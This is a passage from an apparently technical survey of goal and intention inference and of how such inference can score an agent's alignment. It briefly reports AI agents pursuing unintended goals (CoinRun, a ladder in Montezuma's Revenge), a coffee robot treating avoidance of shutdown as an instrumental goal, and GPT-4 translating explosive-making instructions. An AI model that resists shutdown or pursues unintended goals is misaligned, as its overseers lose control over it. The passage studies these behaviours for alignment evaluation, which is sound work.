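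One of those rival models used inverse planning without physics. It reduced each moment to facts such as "the red agent is touching the blue disc" and did not represent force or weight. When the agents were acting independently, it did well at recognising that their relation was neutral but got only 35% of their goals right. It is hard to tell whether an agent is trying to push a disc to a landmark without knowing whether the agent is strong enough to move the disc.

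The other competing models inferred answers directly from the video or the motion, without simulating any plan. SocialGNN, a neural network that Ying and colleagues trained on these animations, got no relations right in the scenes with a contested disc. Two agents pulling a disc in opposite directions move together, much like two agents carrying it, and the network often classified them as collaborators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, also did poorly, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

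SIMPLE appears to explain the videos with the same simulator that produced them, so it probably starts with a nearly correct account of how these agents choose. An observer of an unfamiliar agent would lack that advantage. The comparison with the physics-free planner is still informative about the role of physics, but it is weaker evidence that SIMPLE would infer the goals of agents built by somebody else equally well. It also does not show that people run such simulations in their heads, and Ying and colleagues doubt that anything so slow underlies quick social perception.

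Inverse planning can also take an agent's body into account. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that does this, GenEA, on block building and obstacle courses. In GenEA, plans become exponentially more likely as the kinetic energy of their movements falls, similar to the softmax rule for actions. In one example, the way to rearrange some blocks with the least energy is to pull one out and let gravity drop the others into place. A model without physics would leave out this plan, so it might give a wrong interpretation of someone who carried it out.

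### Learning how agents choose

The softmax rule treats every departure from the best path as random error, but some departures are habits. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who can reach the grocery store equally quickly by going east then north or north then east, but who always goes north first, through a park. If this person heads east one morning, an observer who knows the habit will conclude that they are going to work, which lies to the southeast, while an observer who assumes only efficiency can't tell whether they are going to work or to the store.

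The same applies to the coin and the exit. Under softmax, a coin-seeker is equally likely to start east or north. If earlier examples showed that coin-seekers start east only 5% of the time, one step east would lower the probability of "coin" from 0.50 to 0.07 instead of 0.38. If coin-seekers started east as often as exit-seekers do, the observer would learn nothing from the step about which goal the agent has.

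GRAIL, Elhadad and colleagues' algorithm, can pick up such habits because it learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations. The simplest version trains each policy to copy the action demonstrated in each state. To score a new path, GRAIL calculates the average squared difference between the agent's actions and those each policy would take in the same states. It picks the goal whose policy has the smallest difference, and doesn't produce a posterior.

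Elhadad and colleagues built the park example into a small grid with two goals. They compared GRAIL with GRAQL, a method that works out a policy for each goal by trial and error from a reward. After seeing between 20% and 40% of the path, GRAIL was right every time. GRAQL got an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines how many of the attributions of a goal are correct with how many instances of that goal the method finds.)

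They also tried clumsy agents, which made pointless turns before every move, and agents that took shortest paths. With six candidate goals, the F1 scores were:

| Agent | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, copying | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Clumsy | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Clumsy | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Efficient | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
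| Efficient | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Efficient | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The adversarial version trains its policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Copying did better than GRAQL on clumsy agents and worse on efficient ones, which would make sense if learning from examples helps mainly when agents deviate in a regular way. The numbers are rough because there were only ten paths per goal, seven for training and three for testing. The test agents also had the same habits as the agents in the demonstrations. GRAIL relies on those learned habits to infer goals, so a person who took up a new route would mislead it.

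### Learning what agents want and believe

A single network can also learn to infer the goals of many agents. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and a belief about which places are open. All of them are open, but a pedestrian who thinks a favourite place has closed will go elsewhere. An observer who ignored beliefs could mistake this for a change in preferences.

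The network sees ten of a pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. For comparison, Doering and colleagues ran a Bayesian inverse planner that used the pedestrian's past visits as its prior and knew that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path. The table gives the percentage of walks for which each method's top choice among the 24 places was correct, on walks by pedestrians with combinations of beliefs that the networks had not met in training:

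| Share of path seen | Past visits only | Network, current path only | Network with preferences and beliefs | Bayesian inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 25.8 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| 75% | 13.3 | 40.4 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| 100% | 13.3 | 42.5 | 51.9 | 94.4 |

Halfway through a walk, the best methods were still wrong about two times in three, partly because many of the 24 places lie in the same direction and no method can tell them apart until the routes diverge. In the last row, the pedestrian has already arrived, yet the network with preferences and beliefs still gets nearly half the destinations wrong. Doering and colleagues explain that this network averages over all the positions on the path, so the final one has little effect on the result. The planner doesn't have this problem, because it was built on a nearly correct account of how pedestrians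 move.

Estimating preferences separately lets the researchers change them and see how the predicted destination changes. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for food, the prediction shifted towards places to eat. The belief estimates were much weaker. In validation, the network had an F1 score of 0.33 for finding the places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, and a version without belief estimates predicted destinations about as well. So a method can predict the right destination while getting the agent's beliefs wrong.

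### Goals that aren't places

Most goals in these studies are places to reach or things to move, but people also invent other kinds. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 goals that people made up for a game in which the player chooses the power and angle of a ball's launch. One player awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Another wanted the ball to pass over a conveyor belt without touching a portal.

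Each goal was written as a short program that takes the path of a shot and returns a score. Its building blocks include conditions that must hold at some point during the flight, at the end, or in a given order. The program is a reward function that people can read and take apart. It can express how a shot should travel as well as where it should end up.

Inference then works much as on the grid. A program can score every possible shot, since there are only 100 levels of power and 360 angles. Davidson and colleagues spread some of each shot's score to its neighbours, so that a near miss counts as evidence of what the player was aiming for, and turned the results into probabilities with the softmax rule. Multiplying these probabilities over a player's demonstrations gives the likelihood of each goal. As a proof of concept, they limited the choice to a few candidate programs, one of which was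 the player's actual goal. Choosing from all the programs someone might write would be far harder, and they leave that for later work.

### The list of goals and the model of choice

All these methods need a list of goals to choose from. The list contained three letters in the first maze task, up to six squares for GRAIL, 24 places for the pedestrians and 36 goals for the trapezoids. The compound-goal model allowed a subgoal on any square. The methods can't infer a goal that isn't on the list, just as the CoinRun observer who never thought of the exit couldn't pick it. The result may not look doubtful even when the true goal is missing.

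Suppose the grid also has a switch at (2,4), and the agent is heading for it. Moving east, east, north, north is a good way to start. An observer who considers only the coin and the exit will still give the coin a probability of 0.93. If the observer adds the switch and gives all three goals equal priors, the same four steps yield 0.71 for the switch, 0.27 for the coin and 0.02 for the exit. The coin's original 0.93 reflected only how much better it explained the steps than the exit did.

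The methods also need a model of how an agent with a given goal chooses its actions. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent prefers shorter paths, that it is more likely to take better actions, and that every move has its intended effect. If the model is wrong, an agent that plans badly can look like a competent agent with a different goal.

Learning the model from examples makes these assumptions less rigid, but someone has to label each example with the agent's goal. Doering and colleagues could do this because their simulator assigned the destinations. For a trained agent, the obvious label is the goal that its training rewarded, but that label can be wrong. In CoinRun, examples from an agent rewarded for reaching coins would be labelled "coin" even when the agent was running for the exit. A method that learned from those examples would then mistake other exit-seekers for coin-seekers.

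## How can an aim be told from a mistake, a means or a side effect?

Inverse planning means looking for the goal that best explains an agent's actions, but an action usually has several effects, and the agent may have aimed at only some of them. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises his hand and hits a person who has suddenly stood up. He may have wanted to hit her or only to answer a question.

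Depending on the details, the hit could be any of four things. It is an *end* if he wanted to hurt her for its own sake, and a *means* if he hit her to stop her from answering first. Both count as intended, because the agent aims at them. It is a *foreseen side effect* if he saw that his arm would catch her but was too eager to answer to care, and an *accident* if he didn't notice her getting up. The movement and the bruise can be the same in all four cases, so they alone don't show which it was.

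One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the agent would still make the same choice if the outcome contributed nothing to what it wants. Suppose a man raises his hand and hits a woman. If hitting her would neither please him nor keep her quiet, a man who meant to hit her would have no reason to raise his hand, but a man who wanted to answer a question would still raise it. This *counterfactual test* separates ends and means from side effects and accidents. To separate an end from a means, the observer can ask whether the man would still want to hit her if she were going to stay quiet anyway. Whether an unintended hit was a side effect or an accident depends on whether he foresaw it.

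### Removing an outcome from the decision

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, turn the test into a calculation. They represent a decision as an *influence diagram*, a graph that links the agent's choices to the events they cause and links those events to the value, or *utility*, that the agent places on them. The best policy for the diagram is $\sigma^*$. A set of outcomes $I$ is intended if removing it from the diagram $ID$ changes the best policy,

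$$\sigma^*_{ID \setminus I} \neq \sigma^*$$

and if removing only part of the set would not.

The examples are trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1 to saving a life, −1 to causing a death, −0.1 to the effort of throwing the switch, and 0 to doing nothing.

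| Removed from the diagram | Value of throwing the switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | throw |
| the one death | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | throw |
| the rescue of the five | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | don't throw |
| both | −0.1 | don't throw |

The agent would still throw the switch if the one death didn't matter, so the death is a side effect. The rescue is intended, because without it the agent would leave the switch alone. The last row shows why the set must be as small as possible. Removing the death and the rescue together also changes the choice, but removing the rescue alone is enough.

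In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. The agent intends the trolley to hit him, because throwing the switch would save no one otherwise. But the agent would still throw the switch if the man could survive the hit, so his death is not intended, even though the hit causes it. People judge throwing the switch to be less permissible on the loop than on the plain side track, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same. An intention to harm the man on the loop could explain the difference.

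Intentions can also cover actions that the agent hasn't taken yet. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track. There are five people on the side track, and a second switch leads to an empty branch. An agent who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five people, but if she also throws the second switch, as she plans to, everyone lives. An observer who stopped watching after the first switch could badly misjudge what she intended.

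The calculation needs the agent's utilities, which an observer rarely knows. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore give the observer a prior over what the agent might value and use Bayes' rule to infer values and intentions together. They asked 100 people about 11 versions of the story in which a man called Hank throws the switch. In some versions, his brother is on one of the tracks. In every version, people were more likely to think Hank meant to save those on the main track than to think he meant to kill those on the side track. They were most likely to think he meant to kill when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother.

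The model's output correlated with people's answers at 0.97, but the researchers had fitted its parameters to those same answers. The correlation shows that the model can reproduce this pattern, but not that it would predict a new one. Hank is fictional, so nobody can check whether people were right about him. The fitted prior gives a low probability to an agent wanting people dead, which is reasonable for strangers at a switch but may not be for an unfamiliar machine.

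### Guaranteeing the outcome instead

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, run the test the other way round. Instead of removing the outcome, they guarantee it. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good, had that action been certain to bring the outcome about too. Leaving out some refinements, the condition for a policy $\pi$ and an alternative $\hat\pi$ is

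$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{O_\pi}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcome $O$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Say that the money is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 6, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were sure to get the money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, which is less than 6, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

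An agent can have several reasons for what it does. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax might still give even if they were guaranteed the tax saving without donating. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would make the alternative as good as the chosen action. That set can include all three reasons, but it excludes side effects such as the newsletter that arrives after the donation.

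Means also pass the test. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If somebody guaranteed any of these, the robot could skip that part of its plan, so it intends all of them. Avoiding shutdown is an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. It can matter as much in a safety check as the goal of fetching coffee.

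Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that doesn't require the observer to know the agent's utilities. The observer guarantees the outcome in the actual environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does the best it can under any such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They apply this version to the CoinRun experiments described earlier. The agent trained with the coin always at the end kept running to the end when researchers put a coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when given a coin, so it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues didn't check every combination of outcomes, which would be infeasible, so the coin may still have been one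 of several reasons the first agent ran to the end.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead.

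These demonstrations use a handful of prompts, and Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of the reply as a change of policy. A language model's reply can depend on small details of wording, so a single changed reply is weak evidence. Repeating the test with many phrasings, and with added sentences that guarantee nothing relevant, would strengthen the evidence.

### Goals the agent failed to reach

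An agent can also aim at something that never happens, in which case an observer has to infer the goal from the attempt. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, found that children do this at 18 months. He showed them five new toys, including a dumbbell that could be pulled apart and a box with a button that a stick could press to sound a buzzer. Some children saw an adult succeed with each toy. Others saw the adult try three times and fail, without looking or sounding disappointed. With the box, for example, the adult brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high.

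Meltzoff then gave the children the toys. Those who had seen only failures performed an average of 4.00 of the five acts, and those who had seen successes performed 3.80, not a significant difference. Children who had seen no demonstration performed 1.20, and children who had watched the adult handle the toys in other ways performed 1.00. Most of this last group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements. So children of this age will copy what an adult does, but after seeing a failed attempt, they did what the adult seemed to be trying to do.

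In a second experiment, 60 children saw either a person or a mechanical device pull on the dumbbell and slip off the end without separating it. Of those who had watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concludes that toddlers interpret people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding that infants attributed goals to boxes and balls. The device may have lacked the cues that those displays had, and a test of one device with one toy can't settle whether toddlers attribute goals to objects.

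Meltzoff acknowledges in a footnote that the adult missed on purpose. The adult's real aim was to look as if he were trying, so the children attributed to him a goal that he didn't have.

Failed attempts are difficult for the softmax rule because it treats each bad move as a separate, random slip. But people who lock themselves out of the house have carried out a plan that didn't look far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that make this kind of mistake. Such an agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited, randomly chosen budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The paper's inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. As new moves arrive, it extends the plans and gives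 more weight to the guesses that match those moves.

One of their tests is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. Suppose an agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem when it should have collected more keys first, and so can never reach the gem. A careful planner that wanted the red gem would do this 1% of the time, and an agent that wanted a yellow gem elsewhere would do it 5% of the time, whether or not it planned carefully. With equal priors on the two gems, an observer who assumes careful planning gives the red gem a probability of 0.01/0.06, or 17%. Now suppose the observer thinks that half of all agents are short-sighted, and that a short-sighted agent that wanted the red gem would unlock the door 60% of the time. The likelihood under "red" rises to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.305, and the posterior rises to 0.305/0.355,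 or 86%. Whether the mistake is evidence for or against the red gem therefore depends on how the observer thinks agents plan.

In a pilot study with eight people, SIPS's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumes near-optimal choice with random slips. The comparison of accuracy is less one-sided. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first:

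| Task (number of goals) | SIPS, quarter of path | Near-optimal, quarter of path | SIPS, three quarters | Near-optimal, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53 | 42 | 67 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74 | 44 | 74 | 80 |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 78 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 65 | 94 | 87 | 100 |

SIPS was usually better early on, but the near-optimal model was better in all four tasks once three quarters of the path was visible. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the near-optimal model the full paths in advance so that it could concentrate its calculations on the states that would matter. Without them, it did no better than chance in the gem and server tasks, mainly because the calculations were too large to finish. SIPS also had an advantage, because the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same kind of planner that it assumes. On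 paths made by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task after three quarters of the path.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends goal inference to mistaken actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and mistaken goals, such as spelling "paer" when the word is "pear". In its experiments, people identified which gem an agent wanted as soon as it wasted its key, even though they could see it would never reach the gem. They also settled on "pear" once the letters were stacked in the wrong order, whereas a model that assumes near-optimal behaviour rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". A model that included every kind of mistake matched people's judgements best overall. But when the only mistakes were stray actions in the maze, simpler models that allowed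 only for those did slightly better, so the extra detail helps mainly when agents make more complicated mistakes.

An agent can also plan well and still fail because it is wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They suggest that moves that look poor may be nearly the best ones given the player's misunderstanding of the controls. Their method first estimates a person's beliefs about the controls from tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals in other tasks. The estimated beliefs explained the players' moves better than the game's real physics did. In simulations, a standard method that assumed correct beliefs learned the wrong goals from agents with mistaken beliefs, and estimating the beliefs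 first fixed this.

### When a means becomes the end

An observer who sees a successful action can also get the goal wrong by mistaking a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The guarantee test, which would separate these cases, is whether Alice would still choose the vegetables if she were sure to be healthy whatever she ate.

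The mistake matters more when a system learns a reward function from such choices and then acts on it. Marklund and colleagues analyse an example with a waiting state, a step and a goal. The step has a reward of −1 and the goal has a large reward, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, where it spends an average of, say, 100 moves before it can take the step again. A full round takes an average of 102 moves and yields a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per move, which is the best the agent can do.

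Suppose the learner has mistakenly given the step a reward of 1 instead of −1, still far less than the goal's 20. By the learned rewards, a full round earns 21 in 102 moves, or about 0.21 per move, while standing on the step earns 1 per move. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay on the step forever and never reach the goal. Its true reward will be −1 per move, and no policy does worse than that.

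A learner can mistake a means for an aim when it infers rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. This common method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. But someone may prefer a clip that ends on a step towards the goal because they expect the goal to come next, and the learner then assigns the reward to the step itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single move, the learned reward reflects the future reward people expect from each state rather than the state's own reward.

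Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key it needed to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, but the agent could stand on the ladder indefinitely, and it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever an agent can seldom return to the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. They have proved this only for their three-state example, and they say their formal definition is probably too strict for real systems.

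The agent had learned to pursue as an end something its designers wanted only as a means. The difference became visible when the agent reached the top of the ladder, so an observer who saw only the climb might reasonably say that it was going for the key.

### What the test takes for granted

The counterfactual test needs a model of what the agent believed and valued, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example to show why belief matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves, and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was, but an observer who applied the test to the real facts instead of to Louis's beliefs might conclude that he did.

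An agent's values cause the same difficulty. If Hank sends the trolley towards his brother and away from two strangers, he may think that all lives count equally, or he may want his brother dead. Removing the brother's death from the diagram leaves the choice unchanged in the first case and could change it in the second. An observer who has seen only Hank's choice doesn't know which diagram to use.

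Changing the environment and watching the agent removes the need to assume its values, but we still have to assume its beliefs. One of Ward and colleagues' examples shows the problem. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it. They also suggest that it may have known all along, and that the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. We can't tell from the two replies which explanation is right.

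The agent also has to notice the guarantee and adapt to it. If a cleaning robot keeps sweeping a floor that is guaranteed to stay clean, it might not care about clean floors, or it might not know about the guarantee. Some combination of goal, beliefs and mistakes can explain anything the agent does, so the observer has to settle some of these in another way.

Reddy and colleagues tell aims from mistakes by starting with tasks whose goals they know. One task is not enough, because any moves would make sense if the person believed that every button led straight to the target. They therefore had to use several tasks, or assume that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth. Researchers can reasonably expect a human player to attempt an assigned task, but a trained agent may have learned a goal other than the rewarded one, as in CoinRun.

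## How is goal inference turned into a measure of alignment?

There is no agreed way to score how closely the goals attributed to an agent match the intended ones, and published scores with similar names measure other things, without inferring the agent's goals. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), "goal alignment" means that a simulated user has mentioned everything in its brief. *No More, No Less* (2026) defines "task alignment" for agents that work from incomplete instructions. The score is high when an agent uses the hints it needs and ignores irrelevant directives.

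Research on goal recognition provides formulas for scoring how accurately an observer infers the goal an agent is actually pursuing. An evaluator can use the same formulas to check alignment by replacing the pursued goal with the intended one. The score then measures how well the agent's inferred goal matches the intended goal, so it is only as reliable as the observer's inference.

### Counting answers

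The simplest measure of intended-goal inference is the share of observers who name the intended goal. If 20 people watch the CoinRun agent and 17 say its goal is the coin, the share is 85%. Unintended-goal attribution is the share who name a different goal, such as the exit. The two add up to 100% only if every observer must pick exactly one goal. If observers can answer "none of these" or rate each goal separately, the evaluator needs to report both.

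The share of observers who name the intended goal doesn't show how sure they are. In the earlier grid example, the agent went east, east, north, north. Suppose the coin is the intended goal and the exit is not. Observers who calculated as before and named the more likely goal would all say "exit" after two steps and "coin" after three. The share would jump from 0% to 100%, although the probability they assign to the coin would rise only from 0.28 to 0.64.

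Ties can also inflate an observer's score. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among the goals with the highest posterior probability. Before the agent on the grid has moved, the coin and the exit are tied at 0.5, so the observer's answer already counts as correct. In CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, the two goals would stay tied, and an observer with equal priors would score 100% on both coin-seekers and exit-seekers. The paper also reports the *spread*, the average number of goals that share the highest probability. A spread of two out of two goals would show that this observer can't tell them apart.

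A *confusion matrix* keeps more detail. It has a row for each goal that agents pursue and a column for each goal that observers attribute, and each cell counts how often that combination occurs. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used one to find which goals people confused when judging agents that played Ms. Pacman. A matrix can show that observers mistake exit-seekers for coin-seekers more often than the reverse.

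The grid path gives only one entry, which is in the coin row and, at the end of the path, the coin column. A useful matrix needs many agents. The evaluator also has to know what each agent pursues to choose its row, and doesn't know this in an alignment check.

### Scoring probabilities

If observers give probabilities, intended-goal inference can be the posterior probability of the intended goal $g^*$, and unintended-goal attribution the posterior probability of each other goal:

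$$I = P(g^* \mid \tau), \qquad U(g) = P(g \mid \tau)\ \text{ for each } g \neq g^*$$

At the end of the grid path, $I$ is 0.93 and $U(\text{exit})$ is 0.07. Both values depend on the list of candidate goals. Adding the switch at (2,4) to the list, as in the earlier example, cuts $I$ to 0.27 even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

They also depend on when the observer judges. The table follows the path step by step. The log score in the last column, explained below, is calculated from the unrounded probabilities on the assumption that the agent is actually pursuing the coin.

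| After step | Probability of coin | Probability of exit | Likelier goal | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie | −0.69 |
| east | 0.38 | 0.62 | exit | −0.96 |
| east | 0.28 | 0.72 | exit | −1.28 |
| north | 0.64 | 0.36 | coin | −0.45 |
| north | 0.93 | 0.07 | coin | −0.07 |
| Average of the four steps | 0.56 | 0.44 | coin half the time | −0.69 |

An evaluator could report 0.93 or the average, 0.56, for the same agent and observer. The average is lower because the first two steps favour the exit, which reflects the layout more than the agent's alignment. How early a path reveals its goal is a separate property, called legibility. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) avoids the problem by comparing the probability of the true goal at the first, middle and last judgement points.

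The posterior probability of the true goal is itself a common grade for observers. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) uses it, for example. As a grade, though, it encourages exaggeration. An observer who thinks the coin has a 60% chance and reports a probability $q$ expects a grade of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. The *log score* removes this incentive:

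$$\text{log score} = \ln P(g_{\text{true}} \mid \tau)$$

The same observer's expected score is now $0.6 \ln q + 0.4 \ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$, so the observer does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. A perfect log score is 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability given to the true goal approaches zero, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good judgements.

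On the grid path, the average log score is −0.69, the same as for an observer who ignored the agent and said 50–50 throughout. The average probability of 0.56 looked slightly better than guessing, but the log score gives more weight to the wrong turn after two steps. The *Brier score*, which *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* uses, adds up the squared errors over all candidate goals:

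$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i \left(P(g_i \mid \tau) - \mathbf{1}[g_i = g_{\text{true}}]\right)^2$$

The bracketed term is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The last step of the path scores 0.01, but the average over the four steps is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 that a constant 50–50 prediction would score.

Computing either score requires knowing the agent's true goal. If the agent was an exit-seeker that took an unlikely route, the final log score is about −2.6 instead of −0.07, but intended-goal inference is still 0.93. The evaluator cannot tell from the 0.93 whether the agent was pursuing the intended goal or seeking the exit.

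Observers can also withhold judgement until they are sure enough. To explain opaque agents, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) attributes an intention to an agent in a given state only if the probability that the agent will fulfil it exceeds a *commitment threshold*. The paper measures how often there is an intention to report and how reliable the reported intentions are. Lowering the threshold yields more explanations, but they can be less reliable. The same trade-off arises with posteriors. On the grid path, a threshold of 0.6 produces an answer after each of the four steps, two of them wrong, while a threshold of 0.9 produces only one answer, after the last step, which is right. *Intentional policy graphs*, which develops the approach further, warns that the goals people propose for an agent may be biased or wrong.

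### Calibration

An observer is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 93% of the judgements they make with 93% confidence should be correct. An evaluator can check this only over many agents or many judgements, by grouping judgements with similar confidence and counting how many in each group are correct.

Bayes' rule gives calibrated answers if the observer's priors and model of choice are correct, but they often aren't. On the grid, a confidence of 0.93 would be too high if the agents were much clumsier than the observer assumed, since a rationality parameter of 0.1 justifies only 0.56. *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a program that infers a human operator's goal. In one scenario, the program began all 60 periods favouring the wrong goal, with a confidence above 0.70 in 42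 of them. The goal was hard to judge at those moments because the operator had just switched, and the program largely recovered as it received more observations. But a safety check based on its confidence at the start of a period would have been badly wrong. In their Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues found that people can be overconfident too.

Good calibration is not enough either. An observer who knows that 90% of agents are coin-seekers can give every agent a 90% probability of being one, without watching any of them. This observer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which agents are exit-seekers.

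### Comparing reward functions instead of labels

Comparing reward functions can show how far an agent's goal is from the intended one, whereas labels such as "coin" and "exit" make every unintended goal equally wrong. If the intended goal is to get the coin, an agent that wants the coin but slightly dislikes jumping is nearly aligned, while one that avoids coins is as misaligned as possible.

Two functions with different numbers can express the same goal, so subtracting one function's numbers from the other's isn't enough to compare the goals. On the grid, the original function gave the agent a penalty of 1 for every step until it reached the coin. A second function could give no penalty for a step towards the coin and a penalty of 2 for a step away. The shortest route has a total penalty of 8 under the original function and 0 under the second. A route with one step in the wrong direction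 takes ten steps, and its totals are 10 and 2. The total for every route to the coin is 8 lower under the second function, so both functions rank all the routes the same way.

This is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to a better state and takes it back for moving to a worse one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor:

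$$R_B = \lambda R_A + \gamma\,\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state, taken after and before the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. On the grid, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are 1 and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the coin. Equivalent functions have the same best policies whatever the agent's actions do in a given environment. (They don't always predict the same mistakes. Under the softmax rule, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the rationality parameter by ten.)

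*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a naive distance between reward functions can overestimate or underestimate how much two goals differ. Multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far from the original but leaves the goal unchanged. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by putting each reward function into a standard form in which shaping cancels out:

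$$C(R) = R(s,a,s') - \mu(s) + \gamma\left(\mu(s') - \bar{\mu}\right)$$

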